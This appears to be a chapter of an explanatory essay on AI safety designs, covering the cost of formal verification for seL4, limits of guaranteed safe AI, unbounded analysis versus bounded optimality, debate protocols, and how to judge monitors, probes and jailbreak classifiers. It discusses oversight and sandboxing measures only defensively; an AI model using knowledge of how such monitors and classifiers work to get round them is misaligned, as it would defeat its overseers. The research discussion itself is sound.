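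The seL4 microkernel gives some idea of how much work it takes to prove that code behaves as specified. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, proved that 7,500 lines of its code exactly match a precise description of what they should do. The proof did not cover another 1,200 lines of start-up code or the parts written in assembly language. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of verified code. People wrote it by hand and a program checked it.

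The project took about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design, much new research, and exploratory work that the team never used, so a second kernel might cost less. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the total is $5 million, or about $670 per verified line of code. At that rate, a million-line program would cost $670 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the program's parts would interact in more ways.

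This kind of proof can work very well. The seL4 project's website cites a study that tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor. The researchers made every compiler they tested produce wrong code except CompCert, which has a proof of correctness similar to seL4's and withstood about six processor-years of testing. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* later extended the seL4 proofs to the binary code that the processor runs and to the kernel's control over what each program can access.

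But a kernel's designers decide what it should do and can write that down completely. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can do the same for the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about an AI system's effects. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker similarly says that a proof about harm to the human body would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

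AI systems became much better at writing formal proofs in 2025 and 2026, which should make verified software cheaper. The task suits them because a model can make thousands of attempts and a simple program will reject any that contain a mistake, so developers don't have to trust the model. If a model had written all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, the team might have saved many of its 25 person-years. A fair measure of the saving would be the time people need to verify a kernel of similar size with AI help, including time spent on its specification.

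The proof checker can't verify that the specification describes what people want. In the invented service, the company could specify that no agent ever deletes a file without a backup, because its own software defines files and backups. It could not easily specify that no message from an agent will ever lead to someone getting hurt, because that would require a model of how people react to messages, which a cheaper way to write proofs doesn't provide.

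*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests overestimating possible effects where that is feasible. For example, the company could assume that any message to a stranger might cause harm. This would make the specification easier to write, but the agents could then message almost no one, so the guarantee would remove most of the service's usefulness.

Cheaper proofs are most useful for the software around a model, such as a sandbox meant to keep agents off the internet. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports AI-written verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. A developer that built only verified tools and gave up on generally capable AI could not compete.

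### Should researchers solve the unlimited version first?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the practice of starting with unlimited computing power the "methodology of unbounded analysis". *Unbounded analysis* defends the practice with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a chess-playing machine, the Mechanical Turk, must be a hoax because no machine could play chess. He was right about the hoax, but he didn't know that a machine could choose its moves by searching a tree of possibilities.

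In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess perfectly. It would consider every possible continuation to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best first move. No computer could finish this search, since Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. But he also suggested looking only a few moves ahead and estimating how good each resulting position was, which is how many later chess programs worked. The perfect search defined what those estimates needed to approximate.

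According to Yudkowsky, someone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with less. He thinks work on AI alignment is still closer to Poe's position than to Shannon's, because nobody knows how to write a program that would be a "nice AI" even on an impossibly large computer.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) accounts for a computer's limits from the start. It defines a program as bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. By that standard, Shannon's perfect search is a terrible chess program, because it would run out of time before making its first move. The best program for a real computer may be very different from a shortened version of the perfect one.

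For an AI developer, this would mean asking which monitor prevents the most harm at 20% overhead while raising alerts within 30 minutes. The answer might be a probe, which no one would have found by imagining a perfect human reviewer and then making the reviewer cheaper. Developers have also built classifiers that stop most known jailbreaks by measuring what worked and improving it, without first working out how a perfect classifier would decide.

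It is often too hard to prove that a program is the best possible for its machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it matches the best program when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. This makes proofs easier, but if the factor is a million, the program is useless in practice, just as 20 million judgements per debate would be.

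The history of debate gives some support to both approaches. The 2018 theorem gave Barnes and Christiano a precise claim to test, and the problem they found led other researchers to state exactly when debate that needs less computation would work. Without the idealised version, they might have taken longer to find the problem. But eight years after the theorem, no leading developer is known to use debate in production, while probes and classifiers screen conversations every day. Analysis that ignores cost seems most valuable when nobody knows what a solution would look like, and much less valuable when a company has to choose a safety measure for its next model.

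### How to judge an idealised design

A reader can start evaluating a new proposal by finding the resource it assumes is freely available. HCH assumes unlimited people, the original version of debate assumes unlimited computing, and guaranteed safe AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. More practical plans make similar assumptions. An approval gate may depend on reviewers who never get tired, and a test of a monitor can hide the burden of false alarms if half its cases are harmful.

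It also helps to work out how each cost grows, because a design may save one resource by using far more of another:

| Design | Change in the task | Human work | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH with ten questions per person | One more level | About ten times as much | None |
| Original debate about prime numbers | n rises from 100 to 200 | Twice as much | From one second to 40 million years |
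| Doubly-efficient debate | Twice as many steps | No change | Slightly more than double |
| Proof written by hand, as for seL4 | Twice as much code | Double or more | Very little |

Growth rates leave out the starting amount of work, so assessing a design also requires putting real numbers into the formula. Doubly-efficient debate has the best growth rate for human work in the table, but its proof starts from 20 million judgements.

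Next, the reader can replace each perfect part with a slightly worse one and check whether the guarantee still holds. An HCH tree with three levels can fail most of the time if its copies make one mistake in 1,000 answers. Chen and colleagues' method is designed to tolerate a small share of wrong judgements. A proof about software remains valid no matter how unreliable its author was, but it may not protect anyone if the specification is slightly wrong.

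The best evidence comes from testing a cheap version of the design. Irving and colleagues began testing debate in 2018 with a classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two programs debated by choosing which pixels to reveal. Later experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the results show "some positive signs". Neither kind of experiment measures how much human work debate would save on a difficult task.

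A more informative test would compare debate with the obvious alternative, giving each the same amount of human time. One group of programmers could spend 20 minutes judging a debate about a large code change, while another spent 20 minutes reading the code with an ordinary AI assistant. If the researchers hid a security flaw in some of the changes, they could measure how many flaws each group caught, how many harmless changes it rejected, and how much computing it used.
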